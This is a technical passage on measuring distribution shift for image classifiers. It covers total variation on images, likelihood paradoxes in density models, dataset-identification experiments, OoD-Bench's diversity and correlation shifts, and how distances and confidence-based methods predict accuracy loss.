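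None of these algorithms applies directly to deployment data, because nobody knows P(x) or Q(x) for real inputs. A developer could fit a probability model to each sample and compute the TV between the two models, but the result depends on how well the models fit. For example, if neither model represents the corner pixel, the TV between them will not reflect that pixel turning magenta.

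## Why images are especially hard

A color photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, is a list of 150,528 numbers. Total variation (TV) is hard to estimate on such data because the number of possible images is far larger than any sample. Even an exact value would be of little use, because TV on raw images is often close to 1 for changes that nobody can see. Developers therefore usually measure distances between the distributions of image features, and the result depends on which features they choose.

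### Small differences add up

Suppose each value in an image is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and every mean is 0.01 higher in deployment than in training. If one standard deviation is 60 of the 256 brightness levels, this shift is 0.6 of a level. The TV between the training and deployment distributions of a single value is 0.004, so it is almost impossible to tell from one value which distribution an image came from.

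Averaging all d values of an image cancels most of the noise. The standard deviation of the average is only 1/√d, but its mean still moves by 0.01, so the two distributions of the average lie 0.01√d standard deviations apart. In this model the average contains all the information about the shift, and

TV = 2Φ(0.01√d / 2) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z.

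| Input | Number of values | Gap in standard deviations | TV | Best domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value | 1 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 50.2% |
| 32 × 32 color image | 3,072 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 61% |
| 224 × 224 color image | 150,528 | 3.88 | 0.95 | 97% |

For the larger image, the upper bound on target error is the source error plus 95 percentage points, but a classifier whose predictions barely depend on overall brightness would make about as many mistakes as before.

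Real pixels are not independent, which changes the result. Suppose every pair of values has a correlation of 0.5, because some photographs are bright all over and others dark. Raising every mean by 0.01 now gives a TV of only 0.006, since the natural variation in brightness hides the change. But if half of the means rise by 0.01 and the other half fall by 0.01, in a fine checkerboard, TV is 0.99, because natural variation hides fine changes much less than smooth ones. Compression, resizing and sensor processing all alter fine detail, so they can produce a large TV while the picture looks the same.

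### Thin surfaces that barely intersect

Most lists of 150,528 numbers look like static when displayed as images. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space, and a common hypothesis is that they lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) analyzes how this affects distances between distributions. The paper studies image generators that learn by competing with a *discriminator*, a domain classifier that tries to tell generated images from real ones.

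Two lines drawn at random in a plane cross at one point, but in three dimensions they usually miss each other. Thin surfaces placed at random in a high-dimensional space likewise either do not meet or meet in a set of lower dimension than either surface. If each distribution spreads its probability smoothly over its own surface, that intersection has probability zero under both. A classifier that checks which surface an image lies on is then right with probability 1, so TV is 1. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that such a perfect classifier exists, and that the Jensen-Shannon and KL divergences then take their largest values however close together the surfaces lie, as with the parallel line segments described earlier.

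The exception is a pair of surfaces that coincide over a whole region. Arjovsky and Bottou show that adding a random offset to each surface, however small, eliminates any such region with probability 1. Whether this result applies to a deployment depends on the kind of shift. A new lens or compression setting alters every photograph slightly and so moves the whole surface. If the camera stays the same and only the mixture of scenes changes, such as the proportions of day, dusk and night photographs, both distributions lie on the same surface and TV can take any value.

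They also tested the prediction by training an image generator for 1, 10 and 25 passes through its data, freezing it each time, and training a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy went to 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 training steps, even when the generator had trained for 25 passes and its images looked remarkably good. This shows that the real and generated images were almost perfectly separable, but not why, since small differences accumulated over many pixels would produce the same result.

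Sensor noise thickens the surfaces, but usually not enough to matter. Suppose each deployment photograph is a source photograph plus a fixed pattern of length t, and every value in both sets has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. Then TV is at most 2Φ(t/(2σ)) − 1. If the pattern changes each of the 150,528 values by 0.01 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), t is 3.88. The bound is then below 0.5 only if σ is above about 2.9, nearly three times the full range from black to white.

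### Density models can mislead

A developer can also train a generative model that assigns a density to every possible image, and treat deployment images with a low density as unfamiliar, instead of comparing two samples. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), mainly with a *normalizing flow* called Glow. A normalizing flow converts an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers through reversible steps, so the model can calculate the image's density exactly.

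They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They trained another on FashionMNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, and tested it on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. The table gives their results in bits per value, where a lower number means a higher density.

| Model trained on | Test images | Bits per value |
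|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The model trained on animals and vehicles gave house numbers a higher density than new photographs of animals and vehicles. The gap was 1.075 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, gave the same result. So did Glow models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, when tested on house numbers. A model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than house numbers. Stopping training early did not prevent the effect.

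Nalisnick and colleagues trace the gap largely to the variance of the data, because a model can assign higher density to images whose values vary less. This can happen even when the model's density is exactly right. Let P be a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, and let Q have the same mean but half the standard deviation. The true density of P at a typical input from Q is about e¹¹⁵² times its density at a typical input from P. Yet P almost never produces an input like those from Q, because the region near the center, where the density is highest, has so little volume. According to *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026), two papers from 2021 made the same point about perfect density models.

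Newer models have the same problem when they work on pixels. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) reports that a diffusion model, the type behind many current image generators, still gives SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 after training on CIFAR-10. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes this paradox as the reason generative models are worse at detecting out-of-distribution data than dedicated discriminative models.

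There are two partial remedies. One is a *typicality test*, which flags an image if its density is unusually high or unusually low. It would catch the narrower normal distribution above, and *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports large gains from combining such a test with a new diffusion model. But an unfamiliar image can have an ordinary density, and the test would then miss it. The other remedy is to compare the densities that two models assign to the same image. The house numbers get 2.389 bits per value from the CIFAR-10 model and 2.057 from the SVHN model, so the density ratio correctly favors SVHN by an average of about 1,000 bits per image.

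Estimating TV in this way works only for large shifts. When TV is 0.1, the two log densities typically differ by about 0.3 bits per image, out of a total of about 10,600 bits for a CIFAR-10 image. The models' errors are much larger than that. The CIFAR-10 model needed 3.386 bits per value for its training images and 3.464 for new images from the same collection, a difference of about 240 bits per image from overfitting alone. Two models fitted to different samples from the same distribution could therefore produce a TV estimate close to 1.

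### Guessing which dataset an image came from

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, devised a test that gives a lower bound on TV between real image collections, though they meant it as a check on the datasets. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 popular object recognition datasets to identify which dataset an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for random guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. With only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, the accuracy was 61%, against 20% for guessing.

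The lower bound on TV from a domain classifier extends to this test. With K datasets of equal size, the best guess is the dataset that gives the image the highest density. That density exceeds the density under any one chosen dataset by at most the sum of the other datasets' excesses over it. It follows that

average TV from any one dataset to the others ≥ (K × accuracy − 1) / (K − 1),

which for two datasets is the familiar 2 × accuracy − 1. The 12 datasets therefore have an average TV of at least 0.33, and the car pictures at least 0.51, apart from sampling error.

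Torralba and Efros trained object recognizers on one dataset and tested them on others. When the task was to decide whether an image contained a car, average precision (a score out of 100) fell from 53.4 on the same dataset to 27.5 on the others. However, person classifiers trained on ImageNet scored higher on the other datasets (33.9) than on ImageNet (20.7), because some of the other datasets were easier. So a model can do well on a dataset even when that dataset is easy to tell apart from its training data.

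Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game of guessing which dataset an image came from, using modern networks and three huge web image collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp). A network with 27 million parameters identified the right collection 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. As a control, they drew three sets of images from a single collection, and accuracy on new images stayed at chance. Twenty researchers who could browse the training images for as long as they liked averaged 45.4%.

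Liu and He then looked for trivial explanations. Adding noise to all images, blurring them or changing their colors lowered the accuracy only to between 75% and 81%, from which they concluded that low-level traces were not the main cause. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, disagree. The collections contain images of different original sizes, and shrinking or enlarging an image to a standard size leaves faint traces that noise and blur do not remove. Their evidence comes from several experiments with three network designs:

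- They fed the trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures measuring 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. Textures of 640 × 640 pixels went mostly to CC.
- Shrinking every image to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 × 224 reduced the accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%.
- They shrank each image to the standard size, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences alone reached 88–89%, *more* than with the images themselves.

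To measure differences in content, they used DINOv2, a network that learned general visual features without labels and whose training discourages sensitivity to size and cropping. They sorted its features into three clusters and checked how well the clusters matched the three collections. The table lists the lower bounds on the average TV implied by this result and others. The two papers used different samples, so small differences between rows mean little.

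| Method of guessing | Accuracy | Average TV is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 45.4% | 0.18 |
| Clusters of DINOv2 features | 47.0% | 0.20 |
| Linear classifier on DINOv2 features | 66.9% | 0.50 |
| Network with 7,000 parameters | 72.4% | 0.59 |
| Network with 27 million parameters | 84.7% | 0.77 |
| DINOv2 after further training on this task | 85.7% | 0.79 |
| Best network trained on resizing traces | 89.4% | 0.84 |

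Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections differ much less in content than earlier work suggested. The resizing experiments are strong evidence that size traces explain a lot of the accuracy. The clustering result is weaker evidence that the collections differ little in other ways, because clustering algorithms are not designed to find differences between collections. A linear classifier on the same features did 20 points better. Some of that gap may come from size traces that remain in DINOv2's features, but the clustering result is not enough to tell.

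The average TV distance between the collections is at least 0.84, whether a network tells them apart by their content or by traces of resizing. But the cause of the difference matters to a developer who wants to know whether a model will still work, which is the main reason to measure distance on something other than raw images.

### Measuring in a feature space

The usual remedy is to pass the images through a fixed function, such as a pretrained network, and compare the distributions of the outputs. Good features are much shorter than the image and leave out details like resizing traces. By the data-processing inequality, the TV between features is at most the TV between images, so a small value can mean either that the shift is small or that the features omit it. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* shows that a density model's likelihood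 separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 much better when the inputs were features from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 instead of pixels.

Rabanser and colleagues compared methods for detecting shift. They altered test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 in ten ways, including random noise, rotation and zooming, small changes designed to fool a classifier, and the removal of one class. The change affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. They then ran two-sample tests with a false alarm rate of 5% and counted how often each method detected the shift.

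| What the test compared | 10 deployment images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| A classifier's probabilities for each class | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The same classifier's final answers only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Accuracy of a trained domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The class probabilities did best at every sample size, although there are only ten of them per image. They come from the developer's existing classifier, so they require no extra model. The domain classifier did poorly with few images, partly because half of them were used to train it. For tests based on maximum mean discrepancy, the best features came from an autoencoder's encoder with random, untrained weights. With 1,000 images, tests using these features detected 61% of shifts, compared with 55% for raw pixels.

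The averages combine very different detection rates for different shifts. Using class probabilities from 10,000 images, the test always detected the strongest noise but detected the weakest only 10% of the time. It detected the removal of images of one class 70% of the time.

Some of the shifts that the tests detected were harmless. The COIL-100 dataset contains photographs of objects from all sides. When a classifier was trained on one half of the viewing angles and evaluated on the other, the tests clearly detected a shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests also detected a shift between MNIST's official training and test sets. The images that the domain classifier was most confident about included many sixes, and the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right on average.

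Rabanser and colleagues suggest judging whether a shift is harmful by labeling the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to deployment and measuring the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this meant labeling between 0.1% and 1% of the images.

They acknowledge that any features can miss a shift, since it is easy to construct changes that leave the features' distribution the same, but they suspect that such cases are rare unless someone creates them deliberately. One could also arise by accident. The brightness function described earlier gives day and snow photographs the same output, so a test on that output would not detect a shift from day to snow.

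### OoD-Bench

A developer also cannot tell from a single distance whether deployment contains new kinds of images or familiar kinds with a different relation to the labels. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) splits the shift into these two parts. Let z be a vector of features, with density p(z) in the training data and q(z) in deployment.

- *Diversity shift* is half the integral of |p(z) − q(z)| over features that occur in only one of the two datasets.
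- *Correlation shift* covers features that occur in both. It is half the integral of √(p(z)q(z)) × Σ|p(y | z) − q(y | z)|, where the sum runs over the labels y.

Both lie between 0 and 1. Diversity shift is the part of TV that comes from features that appear in only one of the two distributions. If z is the kind of photograph, only snow counts between P and Q, so diversity shift is ½ × 0.2 = 0.1, although TV is 0.3. Between P and Q′, the missing dusk and night photographs give ½ × 0.3 = 0.15, so the harmless shift again has the larger value.

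As an example of correlation shift, suppose half of all images are red and half are green. Among red images, 90% have the label 1 in training but only 10% do in deployment, and these percentages are swapped for green images. The sum over labels is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 for each color, so the correlation shift is ½ × 1.6 × (½ + ½) = 0.8. The rule for labeling a complete image may still be the same in training and deployment. If so, the covariate shift assumption holds for complete images but not for color alone.

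The estimate needs labels from both datasets and proceeds in five steps.

1. Draw training and deployment images in equal numbers, with every class equally common in both, so that a change in the mix of labels does not count.
2. Train a domain classifier. It condenses each image into 8 features and guesses the image's origin from these features and the label together. For photographs, Ye and colleagues start from a ResNet-18 network pretrained on ImageNet, train it for 2,000 steps, and keep the version that guesses best on held-out images.
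3. Compute the 8 features for every image and rescale them. Then fit a smooth density to the training features, another to the deployment features and a third, w, to all of them together, by placing a small normal distribution on each data point and adding them up.
4. Draw 10,000 points from w. Where the training or deployment density is below 10⁻¹², treat the point as lying outside the overlap and record |p − q|/w. Half the average over all 10,000 points is the diversity shift.
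5. Fit a separate density for each class in each dataset. At points where both overall densities are above 0.0005, compare the two datasets' label probabilities, and average in the same way to get the correlation shift.

A point counts toward neither shift if the smaller of the two densities there lies between the two thresholds. The thresholds are a matter of judgment, and Ye and colleagues describe them as empirical choices.

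Their appendix gives these estimates, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | What changes | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PACS | Visual style | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Office-Home | Visual style | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital that supplied the tissue images | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 |
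| DomainNet | Visual style | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Colored MNIST | Link between color and digit | 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| CelebA | Link between gender and hair color | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
| NICO | Link between background and object | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| ImageNet-A | New test set for ImageNet | 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.05 |
| ImageNet-R | New test set for ImageNet | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.01 |
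| ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet's collection procedure, repeated | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |

ImageNet-V2's images look just like those in ImageNet, yet networks are less accurate on them. According to the estimate, hardly any of its features are new, but their relation to the labels has changed almost as much as in Colored MNIST, where the change is deliberate. This would help explain the lower accuracy. However, ImageNet-V2 has only 10 images for each of its 1,000 classes, which gives a very rough estimate of a density in 8 dimensions, so part of the 0.49 could be noise. Running the same estimate on a random split of ImageNet with equally small classes would show how much.

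The estimate of 1.07 for Camelyon17 is above the theoretical maximum of 1. If w were exactly the average of the other two densities, no point could contribute more than 2, so the estimate could not exceed 1. But the three densities are fitted separately, so a point where w is too small can contribute more than 2 and dominate the estimate.

The estimates also depend on the choice of network. On Colored MNIST, networks of very different sizes mostly gave a correlation shift between 0.6 and 0.8, which Ye and colleagues take as evidence that the method is stable. But on PACS, the estimates of diversity shift ranged from 0.56 to 0.97 with ResNet-18, depending on the held-out style and the random split, and from 0.58 to 2.68 with EfficientNet-b3, a network of similar size. The method is good enough to separate datasets dominated by one kind of shift from those dominated by the other, but not to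 rank datasets with similar values.

General distances did worse than a dedicated estimate at isolating correlation shift. Ye and colleagues tested variants of Colored MNIST in which the link between color and label in deployment started far from its training value and moved closer until the two were equal. Their estimate of correlation shift fell steadily from 0.67 to 0.00, while the earth mover's distance changed only from 0.08 to 0.06 and maximum mean discrepancy from 0.01 to 0.00.

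They then compared 15 training methods designed for distribution shift against ordinary training. None beat ordinary training on both groups of datasets. Two methods that did best under diversity shift did worse than ordinary training under correlation shift, and two that beat it under correlation shift did worse under diversity shift. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) apply the same distinction to tabular data and construct test sets with only diversity shift.

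Ye and colleagues warn that the size of either shift does not measure difficulty. Office-Home has a much smaller diversity shift than PACS, but the methods they tested averaged 62.5% accuracy on Office-Home and 80.7% on PACS. Office-Home has 65 classes and PACS has 7, and neither shift value in the table accounts for this difference.

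## How well distances predict lost accuracy

The bounds in earlier sections limit how far a model's accuracy can fall. Whether a distance also predicts how far it does fall is a question for experiments, and most of them follow the same design:

1. Train a classifier on source data.
2. Collect many labeled datasets with different shifts. For each one, measure its distance from the source data and the classifier's accuracy.
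3. Fit a regression that converts distance into accuracy.
4. Compute the distance for a new dataset with another kind of shift, predict the accuracy, and check the prediction against the labels.

Step 4 is the real test, because a close fit in step 3 shows only that distance tracks accuracy for the kinds of shift used in the fit.

### Thousands of synthetic datasets

Later studies followed the approach of *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (Deng and Zheng, 2020). Deng and Zheng trained one classifier on MNIST to recognize digits and another on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, to recognize 12 kinds of object. Few real datasets have the same classes as the training data but a different distribution, so they made 3,000 datasets of digits and 1,600 of objects. For each one, they took held-out source images, replaced the background with a random patch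 of a photograph, and applied three of six changes, such as rotating the image or altering its brightness. The labels stay the same, so the accuracy on each new dataset can be measured.

They then measured the Fréchet distance between each dataset and the source data, using features from the classifier's second-to-last layer. The rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91 on both tasks, so the classifier usually did worse on more distant datasets. The table shows how well several methods predicted accuracy on five real datasets. Two of the methods were fitted to the synthetic datasets. All figures are percentages.

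| | SVHN (digits) | USPS (digits) | Pascal (objects) | Caltech (objects) | ImageNet (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 25.5 | 64.1 | 86.1 | 93.4 | 88.8 |
| Straight line from the Fréchet distance | 26.3 | 50.1 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 83.2 |
| Neural network | 27.5 | 64.1 | 87.8 | 89.4 | 91.8 |
| Share of images with confidence above 0.7 | 10.1 | 43.6 | 88.3 | 93.3 | 90.2 |
| Share of images with confidence above 0.9 | 7.0 | 32.9 | 78.6 | 87.7 | 81.3 |

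A classifier's *confidence* in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer. The neural network received the distance as well as the mean and a compressed covariance of the features.

The straight line's predictions were 14 points too low on both USPS and Caltech. Caltech's objects are easy to classify because they stand out against simple backgrounds, and the classifier did better there than on Pascal or ImageNet. But those backgrounds are unlike the scenes in COCO, so the Fréchet distance is very large and the line predicts low accuracy. The neural network was only 4 points off. The mean of the features shows which way the data moved, and Deng and Zheng suggest that the network had learned from the synthetic datasets that simple backgrounds can go with high accuracy. Five real datasets are too few to judge how reliable either method is.

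Errors of this size can occur even when the correlation is 0.91. *CAME* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2023) reports a linear correlation between Fréchet distance and accuracy of 0.912 for digits and 0.908 for the COCO objects. At 0.912, a straight line leaves 17% of the variance in accuracy unexplained (1 − 0.912²), so a typical prediction error is about 41% of the standard deviation of accuracy. If that standard deviation is 20 points, the typical error is 8 points, even on the kinds of shift used to fit the line. Peng and colleagues object to such methods mainly because they require the training set, which may not fit on a small device, but the Fréchet distance requires storing only the mean and covariance of the source features.

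### Twelve ImageNet models

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, ran the most informative comparison, because they kept the kinds of shift in steps 3 and 4 strictly apart. They used 12 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, and fitted a separate line for each one to predict its drop in accuracy. To fit the lines, they used 11 synthetic corruptions, including noise, fog and JPEG compression. They then predicted the accuracy on three groups of unseen data:

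- eight other synthetic corruptions, mostly kinds of blur,
- six natural test sets, consisting of three versions of ImageNet-V2, a set of video frames, a set of sketches and a set of paintings and other renditions,
- ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that its creators selected because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong.

The distances included the Fréchet distance and a simple form of MMD, the distance between the two mean feature vectors. Guillory and colleagues also trained a linear domain classifier on the features and measured its success by the proxy A-distance and the AUC. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random deployment image higher than a random source image.

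Guillory and colleagues compared these with two measures based on confidence. *Average confidence* estimates accuracy as the classifier's mean confidence on the new data. Networks are often overconfident, so this estimate tends to be too high. The *difference of confidences* is the mean confidence on source data minus the mean confidence on the new data. Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 76% and a mean confidence of 85% on source data, and its mean confidence falls to 75% on the new data. Average confidence predicts an accuracy of 75%. The difference of confidences is 10 points, and subtracting it from the source accuracy predicts 66%. Guillory and colleagues used the difference both directly, as in this example, and as the input to a regression.

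The table gives the mean absolute error of the predictions in percentage points.

| Predictor | New corruptions | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no drop | 32.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 |
| Proxy A-distance | 5.2 | 33.5 | 110.9 |
| AUC of the domain classifier | 4.2 | 20.7 | 94.0 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 | 71.3 |
| MMD | 4.9 | 10.4 | 73.8 |
| Average confidence | 7.5 | 9.2 | 47.6 |
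| Difference of confidences, without regression | 4.3 | 7.2 | 47.4 |
| Difference of confidences, with regression | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.8 |

(For average confidence on natural shifts, the main text of the paper has 9.2 and the appendix 8.7.)

On new synthetic corruptions, the Fréchet distance did as well as the best confidence measure, and every distance in the table beat average confidence. On natural shifts, MMD removed more than half of the error from assuming no drop in accuracy. But average confidence, which requires neither a regression nor labeled shifted data, removed slightly more, and the difference of confidences with regression halved the remaining error. The AUC barely improved on assuming no drop, and the proxy A-distance was worse. The proxy A-distance's mean error on ImageNet-A was above 100 points, which is possible only because a linear regression can predict an accuracy below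 0% or above 100%.

Across all models and natural shifts, the domain-classifier distances correlated with the drop in accuracy more strongly than the Fréchet distance or MMD did. They still predicted the drop poorly because the relation between distance and lost accuracy varies with the kind of shift. A classifier can lose very different amounts of accuracy on corrupted images and on sketches, even when both are equally easy to tell from ordinary photographs, so a line fitted to corruptions gives wrong predictions for sketches. The predictions also depended on which corruptions were used. When Guillory and colleagues fitted the lines to the eight blur-like corruptions instead of the other eleven, the AUC's error on natural shifts fell from 20.7 to 13.3 points, while the error of the difference of confidences rose from 5.0 to 6.6.

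When the lines were fitted to the natural shifts instead, the Fréchet distance did best. Its error on the two groups of corruptions was 5.6 and 4.5 points, compared with 7.0 and 9.6 for the difference of confidences. The confidence measures usually underestimated the drop in accuracy on natural shifts, and for two kinds of blur the difference of confidences did worse than average confidence. It also gave no improvement for a classifier already trained on synthetic corruptions. Guillory and colleagues suggest that fitting a line to corruptions can mislead for such a classifier, because its training makes it robust to them.

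### Equal distances, different accuracies

Predicting accuracy by regression on a distance assumes that equal distances mean equal losses of accuracy. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, checked this with a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10-C, which contains synthetically corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images. Two corrupted datasets had Fréchet distances of 223.36 and 224.04 from the source data, but the network's accuracy was 61.06% on one and 46.99% on the other. For MMD, a pair with distances of 87.63 and 88.35 had accuracies of 66.53% and 47.73%.

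Xie and colleagues chose these pairs to make a point, so the pairs show how large the gap can be, not how large it usually is. Still, the corruptions are the kind of shift for which distances predicted lost accuracy well in the comparison by Guillory and colleagues. A regression can have a small average error over many corruptions and still be wrong by 7 points or more on some of them.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that a network condenses each image into two features, and that its last layer looks only at the first feature, answering "cat" if it is negative and "dog" if it is positive. In the source data the two classes are equally common. Cats center on −2 and dogs on 2 in the first feature, both center on 0 in the second, and each feature varies within a class with a standard deviation of 1. The source accuracy is 97.7%. Now consider four deployments:

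| Change in deployment | Fréchet distance | Distance between means | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes move by 2 in the first feature | 4 | 2 | 75% | 94% |
| Both classes move by 2 in the second feature | 4 | 2 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| The classes move apart, to −4.1 and 4.1 | 4 | 0 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| The features stay the same, and the labels swap | 0 | 0 | 2.3% | 97.7% |

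(The last column assumes that the classifier's confidence is accurate on source data.)

The Fréchet distance is the same in the first three rows because it measures how far the features moved, not where they moved relative to the boundary between the classes. The features come from the model, so the distance depends on most of the network, but not on the last layer, which determines the answers. The shift in the third row improves accuracy, much as Caltech's simple backgrounds do. The fourth row is a concept shift, which leaves every input distance at zero. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that more unlabeled data doesn't help either when the kind of shift is unrestricted, because it determines Q but not the label rule.

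A regression fitted to many shifts averages over directions like these. It predicts well when the new shift moves the features in similar directions, which would explain why a regression fitted to synthetic corruptions predicts the lost accuracy on other synthetic corruptions well. Sketches and video frames presumably move the features in other directions.

Xie and colleagues propose a score that does not use the source data. They group the deployment images by the class that the model predicts, find the center of each group in feature space, and average the squared distances from these centers to the center of all images, weighting each group by its size. The logarithm of this average is the *dispersion score*. In the small example, it would rise when the classes move apart and stay the same when both move in the second feature. On CIFAR-10-C, a straight line from the score to accuracy accounted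 for 97.2% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.972). The tightness of the clusters within each class did not matter. A developer still needs some labeled shifted datasets to convert the score into an accuracy.

### Thresholds on confidence

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods for predicting accuracy without labels by whether they use the model's outputs, the discrepancy between training and test data, or the agreement between several models. Methods that use the outputs have received much of the attention since Guillory and colleagues published their results.

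Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed *average thresholded confidence* in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The photograph classifier has a source error of 4.4%, so the developer finds the confidence level below which 4.4% of held-out source photographs fall. Suppose it is 0.62. If 15% of the deployment photographs fall below 0.62, the estimated target error is 15%. The classifier can be systematically overconfident without harming the estimate, as long as the share of photographs below the threshold still matches the error rate after the shift. The method requires no labelled shifted datasets and no regression. Garg and colleagues apply the threshold to either the confidence itself or the entropy of the class probabilities, which also reflects how the remaining probability is spread.

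Garg and colleagues compared it with four alternatives. One is a form of importance weighting that estimates the density ratio of the model's confidence, which is a single number, instead of that of the images. Another trains two models on the same data and estimates the error as the share of deployment inputs on which they disagree. The table shows mean absolute errors in percentage points, after Garg and colleagues adjusted the model's confidence to match its accuracy on source data.

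| Shift | Importance weighting | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement of two models | Thresholded confidence (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural | 5.7 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, natural | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 10.1 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images, later years | 4.3 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| MNIST to other digit collections | 16.0 | 14.8 | 14.6 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
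| 17 animal classes, familiar subtypes | 11.1 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| The same classes, new subtypes | 27.0 | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| 26 classes of objects, new subtypes | 31.5 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence had the lowest error in every row. The comparison leaves out the Fréchet distance and MMD, and it uses the difference of confidences without regression, so the margin over the best method of Guillory and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Fitting a regression to familiar subtypes of the 17 animal classes reduced that method's error on new subtypes from 24.4 to 13.3 points. Thresholded confidence had an error of 10.2 points in the same experiment, without any fitting.

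New subtypes were hard for every method. The classes stay the same, but they consist of kinds of animal or object that the training data lacked, just as the photograph classifier's training data lacked snow. The model often misclassifies such inputs with high confidence. The same problem appears in a milder form in the small example. When both classes move by 2 in the first feature, thresholded confidence predicts an accuracy of 92%, slightly better than the 94% from average confidence but still 17 points too high. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can work for every kind of shift, so good results always depend on some assumption about the shift.

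### Accuracy on the line

The experiments described so far keep the model fixed and vary the dataset. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) instead fixed a pair of distributions, trained many models on the first, and plotted each model's accuracy on the second against its accuracy on the first. The models, more than 3,000 in all, ranged from nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests to large neural networks.

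For many shifts, plotting models' accuracy on the shifted data against their accuracy on the original data gives an almost exactly straight line when both axes use the *probit* scale. This scale converts an accuracy to the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a normal distribution's cumulative probability equals that accuracy, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The R² was 0.996 for ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 across 219 models, 0.995 for CIFAR-10 and a re-collected version of its test set across 1,060 models, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

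The line relating target accuracy to source accuracy is usually well below the diagonal where the two are equal. Distance bounds cannot describe this pattern, because they allow any arrangement of points within a band around the diagonal. Miller and colleagues found that target accuracy was highly predictable and clearly lower than source accuracy.

They explain how this can happen with a simple model of two classes. Each class is a normal cloud of inputs in d dimensions with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the classes center on μ and −μ. The shift multiplies the centers by α and the standard deviation by γ, and also moves the center of each class by a length β in a random direction, opposite for the two classes. For a linear classifier that does not depend on this random direction,

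probit of target accuracy ≈ (α/γ) × probit of source accuracy.

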